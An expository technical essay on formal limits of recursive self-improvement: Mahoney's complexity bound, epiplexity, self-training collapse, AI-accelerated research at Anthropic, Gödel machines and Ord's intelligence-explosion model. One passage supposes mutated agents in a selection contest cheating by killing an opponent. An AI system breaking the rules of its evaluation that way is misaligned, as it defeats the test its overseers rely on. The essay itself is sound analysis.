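An infinite sequence is deep if, for every computable time limit, the gap between the time-bounded and plain complexity of its first n symbols grows without bound. *Relativized depth* (2021) lists the known result that every computable sequence is shallow. If we write out all the programs of a closed process one after another, we get a computable sequence. The complete history is therefore shallow, even if many of the individual programs are deep, because the time limit can be as long as the process requires.

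Depth also doesn't measure usefulness. The strings xₙ in the constructed example above have no use, but they are deep because finding them takes an enormous search and every fast program for them is nearly as long as the string itself.

### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues tried to separate useful structure from data that merely looks random. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the average length of the data when encoded with its predictions. The program's length is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The average length of the encoded data is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount that stays unpredictable. Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better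 than a tiny one that always assigns each side a 50% probability.

Their main theorem about deterministic computation concerns entropy. A cryptographic generator stretches k random bits into n bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. For an efficient observer, the output has nearly n − k bits more entropy than the input, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant. A deterministic program can therefore create information for a limited observer, but in this case the observer cannot use it to predict anything.

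Finzi and colleagues prove much less about structure. They show that if one-way functions exist, some kinds of data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They call this amount "very modest". Unlike Mahoney's limit, it is a minimum, so the epiplexity may be far higher.

For evidence that computation creates structure, they turned to experiments with cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule set each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained neural networks to predict the row 48 steps later from the starting row, using three rules:

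| Rule | What the networks did | Epiplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Learned to predict it almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Kept improving with more computation | High | Medium |

All three rules have eight-bit descriptions, and all three automata did the same amount of computation. K would therefore give no reason to expect much difference between them.

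The epiplexity figures are estimates, because nobody can search all possible programs. The simplest method adds up how far the network's error during training exceeds its final error. A network that keeps improving for a long time has presumably absorbed a lot of structure. A more rigorous method measures how many bits it takes to encode the training of one network by another. The simpler method usually gives figures several times larger, but the two methods agree fairly well on which data has more structure.

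In a further experiment with rule 54, the amount of structure depended on the observer's computation budget. With small budgets, the best networks predicted the final row directly, probably by learning how moving patterns travel and collide, and estimated epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, networks that wrote out 16 successive states did better, and estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped. These networks probably had enough computation to simulate the rule, which takes a much shorter program than a catalogue of patterns. The chess generator is likewise much shorter than its table but needs more computation.

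Finzi and colleagues also tested whether the extra structure is useful. They trained networks on chess games, putting either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. After further training, those networks were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. The researchers caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

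The most relevant question for Mahoney's model is whether epiplexity has a limit like the one for K. The proof for plain K works because a program's output cannot contain much more information than the program and its input. Finzi and colleagues think epiplexity probably has no such limit, even if the observer has more time than the program that generated the data, but they have not proved this.

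Their reason is that predicting something can require more skill than producing it. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues. To test this, they generated sequences of 512 symbols from a random table of the probabilities of each symbol following another. The networks saw part of the table and had to predict the sequence. They learned to use the visible entries and to estimate the hidden ones from the symbols so far, although the generating program did no estimation. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

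According to *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a simulator of financial crises can teach a risk model a great deal, but the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's source code. This complication also affects closed processes such as Mahoney's model, where the seed already contains the code for everything that follows. But source code helps only a learner who has time to run it. Someone with the chess generator can do without the table if they have five months to run it, but not if they have only one second.

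## What the ban on outside input rules out

Someone with the chess generator can rebuild the whole table because nothing enters the computation after it starts. Mahoney's bound depends on the same condition. In his definitions, every program receives the same input, −1, when it writes its successor, so no new information can enter the sequence.

The ban covers data, random bits, outside tests and changes in the environment. The table gives an example of each and the most it could add to a program's information content in one generation, leaving out constants and end markers.

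| Excluded input | Example in one generation | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A megabyte of camera images | 8,000,000 bits |
| Random bits | 100 coin flips | 100 bits |
| An outside test | A person picks the best of 1,024 possible successors | 10 bits |
| A changing environment | A report of which of 16 companies had the best day on the stock market | 4 bits |

When a person outside the system uses a test to choose one successor from 1,024, the choice can add about 10 bits of information, even though the person sends no data. Over a million generations, such choices could add about 10 million bits, whereas a process with no outside input can add only 28 bits plus a constant.

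An input counts as outside only if the process could not have computed it. Suppose a fixed 10-kilobyte program, rather than a person, picks the best successor. We can copy that program into the seed, and then the sequence needs no outside test. The program's choices add at most 80,000 bits plus a constant, however many generations it judges. We can also copy in a simulated world with fixed rules, but not human judgement or the stock market, because nobody has a program that reproduces them.

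### The bound with input

Let Rₙ be a record of everything the process receives before generation n, with a separate entry for each generation. We change one step of the routine in the original proof. Each time it runs a program on −1, it also gives the program the next entry from the record. The routine then prints Pₙ, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(Rₙ) + K(n) + c

In a closed process the record is empty, which gives the original bound. Otherwise the bound grows at a rate that depends on the input. If each generation receives 100 unpredictable bits, K(Rₙ) grows in proportion to n and reaches about 100 million bits by the millionth generation. If generation i receives i bits, the total is about n²/2 bits, and if the input doubles every generation, the bound grows exponentially. Growth is then limited only by how much information the outside world supplies, which is why McCabe considered the issue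 moot for real devices.

The bound depends on the record's information content, not its length. A feed that sends each generation a million new digits of π adds almost nothing to the bound, because a short program can recreate the record from n, though the feed could still save the programs a lot of computing. Since the bound is only an upper limit, a program that discards its input may gain nothing.

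### A hundred coin flips per generation

Suppose each of the programs that print t + i receives 100 coin flips when it writes its successor. The successor stores these flips, along with all the earlier ones, in a part of its text that it never reads. By the millionth generation, the text contains about 100 million flips. A short routine could extract them from the program, and a record of coin flips almost never has a much shorter description, so the program's information content is almost certainly at least about 100 million bits.

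With the flips, the program still prints t + i, and each successor is still ahead of its parent by one. The flips have added 100 million bits to K without making any program better.

Random bits can help a program decide which changes to try during a search. But a pseudorandom generator usually works just as well, and it adds only its short code and a starting number.

### Yudkowsky's reply to the complexity argument

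In November 2008, seven weeks after Mahoney announced his draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on the same subject. He doesn't mention Mahoney, but was answering a general argument that closed systems cannot increase their Kolmogorov complexity, and that an AI therefore needs a rich flow of sensory data to improve.

Yudkowsky accepted that no closed system can increase its complexity without a source of true randomness. De Blanc had refuted this in June as a claim about a system's state at a particular time. A reader of the essay corrected Yudkowsky by pointing out that specifying the present state takes extra bits for the number of moments that have passed. The K(n) in Mahoney's bound is a term of this kind. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the whole history at once. He suggested that the laws that generate a universe might fit into 500 bits, while a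 single planet takes far more, because a description also has to say where in the universe the planet is.

Mahoney gave the example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and then prints the highest-scoring one. However intricate the winner looks, its information content is no higher than that of the program that defines the contest. But if someone intervened and made a few million random changes, the information content would rise sharply. Random changes raise it fastest, because changes made for a purpose could be described more briefly by stating the purpose than by listing them.

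The essay then considers the best argument that complexity matters. No program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop. A program could answer correctly for every program of up to N bits, but it would have to contain about N bits itself. Legg's theorem sets the same kind of limit for predictors. So it seems that a system could handle more cases by taking in information from outside.

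Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur. A solver needs about N bits to reach N, but having N bits isn't enough. He notes that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also increases complexity.

He also asks how an observation could give a system mathematical knowledge that it could not have reached alone. Suppose it sees a brilliant proof written in the sky. A closed system with unlimited memory could have listed everything it might see, up to some length, and worked out its reaction to each item. The proof would be on the list. The system could also simulate a universe with other minds in it and read their books. By looking at the real sky, it would learn where in the universe it is, but very little mathematics.

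The remaining possibility is a light in the sky that flashes to show whether each program halts. Yudkowsky thought this would help only if the environment were magic and the system came into existence already trusting it.

The light also shows that K is a poor measure of an input's value. After the light has reported on the first million programs, the record is a million bits long but contains at most 28 bits of information plus a constant, because it can be reconstructed from the number of programs that halt. Someone with that number can run all million programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The light therefore adds far fewer bits than a million coin flips, which would add about a million bits but no ability, yet if it keeps flashing, it gives the system an ability that no closed system can have.

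Yudkowsky's last example is a 400-bit program that runs a universe in which a civilisation spreads across galaxies and does science for trillions of years. A human brain contains far more than 400 bits, since it takes a lot of information to single out one particular brain, but the civilisation would be much more powerful. He accepts that there is a limit, though few people would be disappointed by an AI that reached it. A closed mind should not be able to exceed such a civilisation in mathematics, or work out, for example, the longest time that a 100-state Turing machine can run before halting.

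### Objections from readers

A 500-state Turing machine can solve the halting problem for every machine of up to 50 states, as readers of the essay pointed out after Yudkowsky wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if one did. It contains a component that produces a number at least as large as the running time of any 50-state machine that halts. The 500-state machine then runs the machine being tested for that many steps, and if the tested machine hasn't halted by then, it never will. One reader cited a known result that the component can be built with fewer than 156 states.

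Yudkowsky conceded the point but replied that even a superintelligence would have no reasonable way to find that particular machine. The mistake does make his opponents' premise look stronger, because the right few hundred states would greatly extend what a system could do. But a system that received those states from outside could not tell them apart from a similar set that gives wrong answers.

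Another reader argued that the system wouldn't have to trust the light blindly. Yudkowsky replied that the system couldn't easily check a report that a program never halts, so the light might be only slightly smarter than the system. The reader answered that the system could use the light to get proofs, which it could check. It could ask about a program that searches for a proof of some theorem and halts only if the first binary digit of the proof is 1. It could then ask about each remaining digit to get the whole proof. After enough correct proofs, it would have ordinary evidence for trusting the light on other questions.

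For real machines, the most important objection concerned computing time. Many problems, such as factoring, have answers that seem hard to find but are easy to check. A system with limited time could receive the factors of a huge number, multiply them to check, and so learn something it could never have worked out in practice, without taking anything on faith. One reader pointed out that this is roughly the P ≠ NP conjecture. Yudkowsky replied that the discussion assumed unlimited computing power. That is a fair answer for Mahoney's model, which lets a program spend any amount of time on its successor, but not for a computer with limited time.

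### Tests that a parent could set

In June 2008, Mahoney considered tests that a parent could give its children, which also used problems with easily checked answers. Other list members had suggested winning an election or making a hit film as signs of more than human intelligence. He objected that the judges in these cases are large groups of voters or film-goers, who are collectively more intelligent than any individual.

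Mahoney's first idea was a game of chess to the death, in which an agent plays a randomly changed copy of itself and the loser dies. After many rounds, the survivor should play very well. But a random change might also make the copy break the rules, for example by killing its opponent after losing its queen. Even if no agent cheats, improvement stops once the agents have solved chess.

Factoring larger and larger numbers has no such end point. Mahoney objected that nobody had proved factoring to be hard. People believe it is hard because many have failed to find a fast method, so an agent that succeeds has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than they were. Even if a type of problem were proved hard in general, many cases would still be easy. In the subset-sum problem, for instance, the task is to find numbers in a list that add up to zero. This seems to be very hard in general,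 but the answer is obvious if the list contains both 1 and −1.

A simple program can multiply two large random primes almost instantly, but as far as anyone knows, finding the primes from a large enough product is extremely hard. Mahoney therefore went too far in concluding that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

Mahoney then considered letting the parent make up its own puzzles, which might or might not be hard. The parent competes to the death with its child, a randomly changed copy that keeps the parent's memories. He thought that, on average, the winner would be at least slightly more intelligent than the loser. But he believed that random changes make the average child less intelligent than its parent, and that the contest would not detect intelligence well enough to make up for this.

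Invented figures show how serious this could be. Suppose that of every 1,000 changed copies, 999 are slightly worse than the parent and one is slightly better, and the better player wins 60% of contests. About 400 of the worse copies would then beat their parent by luck, while the better copy would win only 60% of the time. There would be more than 600 harmful replacements for each useful one.

Longer contests would solve this problem, but only if the puzzles measure the right ability. If each contest consisted of 1,001 puzzles and the better player had a 60% chance of winning each, the worse player would win the majority less than once in a billion contests. If the puzzles measure the wrong ability, adding more of them selects for that ability more reliably.

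All these tests use random changes or random puzzles, so as described they violate the ban on outside input in the model Mahoney drafted three months later. They would comply if they used a pseudorandom generator, but the survivors' information content could then grow only logarithmically, no matter how well they played.

### Training on a model's own output

A language model can generate the text that trains its successor, which raises the question of who or what decides whether the successor is better. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyse the case in which the successor learns only to imitate its parent. Let Q be the probabilities that the parent gives to different texts and R those of the successor. The average training loss on the parent's texts is

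H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the unpredictability of the parent's output, which training the successor cannot change. The second term measures how far R is from Q and reaches its minimum of zero when they are equal. Perfect training therefore produces an exact copy of the parent, and no model, however good, would have a lower loss than that copy.

A successor that learns from a limited number of samples can be worse than its parent. Suppose a model produces one of two words with equal probability, and each successor copies the frequencies in 1,000 samples from its parent. Chance shifts the frequencies a little each time. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two samples differ, and by this measure each generation loses an average of a thousandth of its parent's diversity. After 1,000 generations, about 37% of the original diversity remains on average, and eventually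 one of the words disappears.

Outside data can correct a model's errors even if its share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues show this in a simplified setting without sampling noise, where each generation mixes its parent's probabilities with a fixed set of correct ones. The table compares two schedules for the share of correct probabilities in successive mixtures. In the first, the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. In the second, each of these is squared, giving 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on.

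| Updates | Error left with shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Error left with shares 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … add up without limit, so the error disappears. If the shares are instead the squares of these, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, they add up to only about 0.64, and half of the error stays forever. Whether the error disappears depends on the total outside influence, not on whether the share stays above some minimum. Mahoney's bound with input likewise depends on everything received so far.

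But Zenil and colleagues use "closed" differently, to describe a loop in which the model's own output supplies the training targets, the evidence and the tests, with no independent check. The rules of chess count as an independent check even if the program has contained them from the start, and so does a proof checker. AlphaZero's self-play is therefore open in their sense, but closed in Mahoney's if its random choices come from a pseudorandom generator. A model that imitates truly random samples of its own output is closed in their sense, but it breaks Mahoney's ban because the randomness comes from outside the program.

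A closed process in Mahoney's sense can improve forever, while pure self-imitation cannot, because Mahoney's goal function stays fixed and doesn't depend on how the current program rates its own output. Zenil and colleagues consider the difficult case to be a system that must also improve its own tests, since it may start to count agreement with itself as success. Mahoney faced the same difficulty when he gave the parent program sole authority over its children.

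Zenil and colleagues also use *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a program has data about an unknown mechanism, neither processing the data nor flipping coins can increase the program's mutual information with the mechanism, although storing the flips would increase K.

More computation can still make more of the data usable. Suppose a list of 1,024 digits contains a single 1 in a random position, which takes 10 bits to specify. A program that has read half the list has gained 5.5 bits on average. Half the time it has found the 1 and gained all 10 bits. Otherwise it has ruled out half the positions and gained one bit.

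### What current systems take in

An early program that rewrites itself nearly complies with Mahoney's ban. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* starts with a seed "improver", which receives a program and a rule for scoring it. The improver queries a language model several times for a better version and returns the best one. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code.

The language model, the scoring rule and the tasks all come from outside the improver, but none of them has to change during the process. We could store them in the seed and use a pseudorandom generator for the language model's choices. The process would then be closed in Mahoney's sense, but the seed would be huge. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters is 1.6 trillion bits long, and most of the knowledge stored in it comes from text that people wrote.

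More recent models help develop and run their successors. Simon Willison (2026) transcribed a video in which Anthropic explains that moving Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. In 2026 the company used its Mythos model to move Claude to AMD's chips. Mythos had Claude running on them in three days, with almost no human intervention, and wrote or adapted nearly all of the low-level code. People still chose the task, and AMD supplied the chips that the code had to work on.

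Researchers at AI companies now use such agents heavily. Willison also describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

That figure measures how much AI is used, not how much it helps. METR (2026) used an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic to estimate the benefit. Research output need not have grown as much, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding took up half of the job before AI, one standard economic formula gives a gain of 8 to the power ½, or about 2.8 times. All the formulas METR considered gave more than 2, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

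For the pace of model improvement as a whole, the most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used an index of benchmark scores and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. They obtained these figures:

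| Method | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Combined with the main estimate, this would mean that AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that without it Anthropic's progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

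Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence for this acceleration concerns tasks with clear answers. Success on these tasks can be tested independently, as in the cases where Zenil and colleagues expect improvement to be possible. The acceleration may be smaller on work that is harder to grade.

Anthropic's process breaks every part of Mahoney's ban, because new data, new chips, benchmarks and researchers' decisions all enter between one model and the next. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. If a company added ten terabytes of new text between two models, the bound with input would let information content rise by trillions of bits,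 even after good compression, so it would place no useful limit on the next model.

The process would still be open if people withdrew from it but new data kept arriving. In the video, Anthropic predicts that Claude will eventually discover "compute multipliers" entirely by itself. A fourfold multiplier is a method that needs 25 units of computing to train a model that used to need 100. Mahoney's bound would not prevent such discoveries even if the data also stopped, because a training method that reaches the same result in a quarter of the steps need not contain more information than the old one.

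## Formal models that measure self-improvement differently

Several other formal models of programs that write programs measure search time, utility or growth in capability instead of information content. Their results look much better for self-improvement than Mahoney's, but they are all compatible with his bound.

### Searching a finite set of programs

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, starts with a finite set of programs, each of which generates other programs from the set. Every program has a score, and lower is better. The process has three steps:

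1. Start with any program in the set.
2. The current program generates another at random, using its own fixed probabilities.
3. If the new program has a lower score, it becomes the current program. Otherwise the old one stays. Go back to step 2.

The aim is to reach the best program in the set. Wang's example has four programs, and program 1 is the best. The table gives the probability that each program generates itself or each of the others.

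| Current program | Generates 1 | Generates 2 | Generates 3 | Generates 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% |

A program's score is the number of steps that the process needs, on average, to get from that program to program 1. This looks circular, since the number of steps depends on which replacements the process accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoids the circle by working outwards from the best program:

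- Program 1 scores 0.
- If the process accepts only program 1, then program 2 needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 steps on average, program 3 needs four, and program 4 never gets there. Program 2 has the lowest figure, so its score is 4/3.
- Programs 3 and 4 can now switch to program 2 as well. Program 3 generates program 1 or 2 half the time, so it waits two steps on average. In half of these cases it has reached only program 2, which needs another 4/3 steps, so the total is 8/3. Program 4 waits about 1.724 steps for program 2 and then needs another 4/3, which makes about 3.057. Program 3 has the lower figure, so its score is 8/3.
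- Program 4 never generates program 3, so its score stays at about 3.057.

Program 3 chooses uniformly at random, so without switching it would take four steps on average to find program 1. Switching to program 2 whenever it comes up reduces the average to 8/3, because program 2 is better at finding program 1. This score measures only how well a program writes successors, and Mahoney's definition doesn't require a successor to be any better at that.

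In *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, a version of the work on a university course page, Wang suspected that this way of scoring is the best possible. That is probably right, since the process switches to a new program exactly when it has a shorter average wait ahead of it than the current one.

### The simulation

Wang then simulated random sets of programs, doubling the set size from 2 to 2²⁰ (about a million), with ten repeats for each size. The first program in each set could generate every program in the set with equal probability. Each of the others could generate only a random selection of programs, usually 10 to 100, with random probabilities.

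The average number of steps from the first program to the best one grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the set's size (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit), so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. If the first program had kept choosing at random without handing over to a better one, each doubling would have doubled the number of steps, reaching about a million for the largest set.

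All 100 further runs on a set of 2²⁰ programs found the best program. Until then, the current program's rank in the set improved roughly exponentially, which explains why the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the set's size. If every few steps cut the rank by the same factor, the total number of steps depends on how many times we can divide the set's size by that factor.

However, the process started with the scores, and Wang notes that computing them takes longer than trying every program. For the largest set, the computation covers nearly 60 million links from one program to another, while trying every program takes about a million tests. The simulation therefore shows how fast the search is when the scores are already known.

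A practical version would need a score that takes little computation. Wang suggests giving each program a design task and grading the result, but does not say how the process would behave if the grades were noisy or biased.

### Why the two logarithms mean different things

In the simulation, the number of steps needed to search a set of programs grows logarithmically with the number of programs in it. The size of the set that the process can search therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if each doubling of the set took three more steps, 30 more steps would be enough to search a set about a thousand times as large.

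In Mahoney's bound, the information gained grows at most logarithmically with the number of rewrites, so going from a million rewrites to a billion allows only about ten more bits. Logarithmic growth is a drawback here because it limits a gain, but it would be an advantage if it described the resources a program needs.

Both results can hold for the same process. If a pseudorandom generator makes the random choices, Wang's process is closed. We can describe the program it finds as "the program in this set with score 0", so the program contains at most a constant amount of information more than the set and its scores. The search is useful because it finds the program quickly, even though the starting data already determine the program.

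The process would not count as self-improving under Mahoney's definitions, which require endless improvements, because a set of a million programs allows at most 999,999 replacements.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that uses proofs instead of ready-made scores to decide whether to rewrite itself. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

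The machine starts with a problem solver, which need not be good, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function. The utility might be the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime, taking into account the resources that computation uses.

The proof searcher looks for a new piece of software together with a proof of this statement:

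expected utility of switching now > expected utility of leaving the software as it is

When it finds one, the machine switches. The right-hand side includes the option of continuing to search and switching to something better later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the utility function and the axioms, which must be consistent.

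A Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, including its proof searcher. The initial searcher applies Levin's universal search to programs that output proofs, so it has the same enormous constant slowdown. Unlike Levin's method, a Gödel machine can change its own search procedure, so it can remove part of the slowdown if it proves that doing so is useful. It doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of making the change or of continuing without it. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time that the change takes.

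The Gödel machine's main weakness is that it must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it would never find a suitable proof and so would never rewrite itself. *Gödel Machines* therefore gives no general rate of improvement.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* makes a related criticism, that the machine is confined to the consequences of its initial axioms. It can replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from them, and can change its utility function only if the change scores higher under the old one. The criticism is slightly too strong for a machine that receives input, because Schmidhuber lets it record observations as theorems without deriving them. It is correct for a machine without input, but a few axioms can still have very useful consequences, as the rules of chess do.

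### Mahoney's bound and the machine's utility

A Gödel machine normally receives observations and rewards, so only the bound with input applies. But two of Schmidhuber's examples have no input after the start. In one, the machine receives a map and has a fixed time to find a short round trip through all the places on it. In the other, it has to prove or disprove as quickly as possible Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

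With deterministic hardware, both are closed processes, so Mahoney's bound applies. After n rewrites, the software's information content exceeds that of the initial state by at most K(n) plus a constant.

The machine's complete state does gain information at this rate, because the hardware includes a clock that stores the current step number t in binary. Anyone who has the state can read t from it, so the state's information content stays within a constant of K(t). Like the model number in de Blanc's self-copying machine, the clock adds information without making the machine better at anything.

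The utility can grow much faster. In the round-trip example, the reward is 1 divided by the length of the best route. If the original software would have found a route of 2,000 kilometres and the rewritten software finds one of 1,000, the reward doubles. In the Goldbach example, the reward is 1 divided by the time taken, so finishing in an hour instead of a year multiplies it by nearly 9,000. A single rewrite could achieve either gain, although the bound limits the new information from one rewrite to a constant amount.

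Utility can also rise while information content falls. Schmidhuber describes a task in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### A closed procedure with a guaranteed score

*Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms* (MacFie, 2016) describes a closed procedure that prints a series of theorem provers, with a guarantee of how good they will become. Each prover finds a proof if there is one and otherwise runs forever. Its score is the average value of its answers on randomly chosen statements. An answer is worth less the longer it takes, and a run that never ends is worth nothing. If the value falls by about 0.1% per step, an answer after 100 steps is worth 0.90 and one after 1,000 steps is worth 0.37.

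The procedure uses the best prover it has to find a better one. To get a prover with a score above 0.5, for example, it searches for a proof that some suitable program begins with 0, or that one begins with 1. It then extends the prefix one bit at a time until it has the whole program.

MacFie proves that if the axioms establish that some correct prover scores above a given level, the scores of the printed provers eventually reach or approach at least that level. A prover can still be worse than the one before it. Mahoney's bound applies to the nth prover because the procedure is closed, but the scores can still rise from near zero to the highest level the axioms can establish, though they never exceed 1. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

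### Test results instead of proofs

Proofs about the future behaviour of real software are hard to find. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with test results. The system starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent edits its own code to produce new agents, which do the same, and the agents form a family tree.

The system decides which agent should produce the next version by counting the tests passed by each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes four of ten tests and its descendants pass 40 of 50, while agent B passes six of ten and its descendants pass ten of 50. Agent B scores higher on its own tests, but with descendants included, agent A's total is 73% and agent B's is 27%. The system would usually choose agent A.

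On two sets of programming tasks, this family score correlated at 0.78 and 0.63 with how productive an agent's lineage turned out to be. The measures that two earlier systems used had correlations of at most 0.44. On one of the task sets, the best agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the earlier systems.

A theorem connects the system to the Gödel machine in a simplified setting, where proofs use no resources, every rewrite uses the same amount, and only the final agent's performance matters. In that setting, if the system knew exactly how good each agent's best descendant would be, it could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Like the score in the four-program example, this measure depends on the programs a program leads to. The language model and the tests both come from outside the system.

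### Which problems a system can solve at all

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, measures self-improvement by the set of yes-or-no problems that a system could solve with unlimited time and memory. By this measure, a system that only revises itself never improves, even if it also rewrites the part that does the revising. One fixed program could simulate the whole process and so solve every problem the process can solve. The set grows only if the system gets access to something it could not have computed, such as Yudkowsky's imagined light that reports which programs halt.

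*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes from a result of this kind that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. This distinction holds for the range of problems a system can solve, but not for its performance. Lu describes a system with a slow method for answering every question of some type. It works through the questions in order and stores the answers. The number of questions it can answer quickly then grows without limit, while the set of problems it can solve stays the same.

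### Ord's model of intelligence explosions

None of these models predicts how fast capability would grow in calendar time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, addresses that question. It examines the growth of A, a measure of an AI system's cognitive capability. People may still do most of the work of improving the system, and the improvements may use new chips and data.

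AI completes one feedback loop each time it helps to produce better AI. The growth rate depends on how much A rises in each loop and how long the loop takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*.

Many earlier models assume that A grows continuously at a rate of k × Aʳ, where k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, called a singularity. In some of these models, A is computational efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of computing provides. Ord points out that these describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence.

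Real loops take time, and training a new model can take months. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many loops can happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit from loop to loop.

The condition on time is the harder one to meet. Suppose the loops take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on. Their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however much A grows in each loop. If the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, their total is finite. A singularity then occurs even if the loops add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A.

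Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would outgrow every exponential but would still be finite on every date.

Ord illustrates a singularity with an old example from Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

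If a closed sequence of programs could follow the same schedule through better software alone, it would complete its 26th doubling about two seconds before the end of the four years. The resulting program, generation 27, would be 67 million times as fast as the seed. Under Mahoney's bound, it could have only 9 bits more than the seed, plus a constant. Five of those bits write the number 27, and four mark where that number ends.

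Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential once generation times cannot get any shorter, and then level off. This could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

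The shape of the curve also depends on how we measure A. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Taking a logarithm cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, but other changes of measure can. For example, if A is the average time between a system's mistakes on a set of tasks, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, while its share of correct answers only reaches 100%.

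| Model | Quantity measured | What may enter from outside | Growth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | Information content of the nth program | Nothing | At most about log n bits above the seed |
| Wang | Average number of steps to the best program in a finite set | Random choices; the scores are ready at the start | Steps grow with the logarithm of the set's size |
| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | Expected utility | Observations and rewards, or nothing after the start | Every rewrite raises expected utility; no general rate |
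| MacFie | Average value of answers, which falls with running time | Nothing | Scores reach or approach at least any level that the axioms prove attainable, up to 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of programming tasks solved | A language model and test results | 56.7% for the best agent on one task set |
| Lu | Problems solvable with unlimited time and memory | Answers from a specified source | None from self-revision alone |
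| Ord | Cognitive capability | Human work, data and hardware | Depends on the gain per loop and the generation time; a singularity only if the generation times have a finite total |
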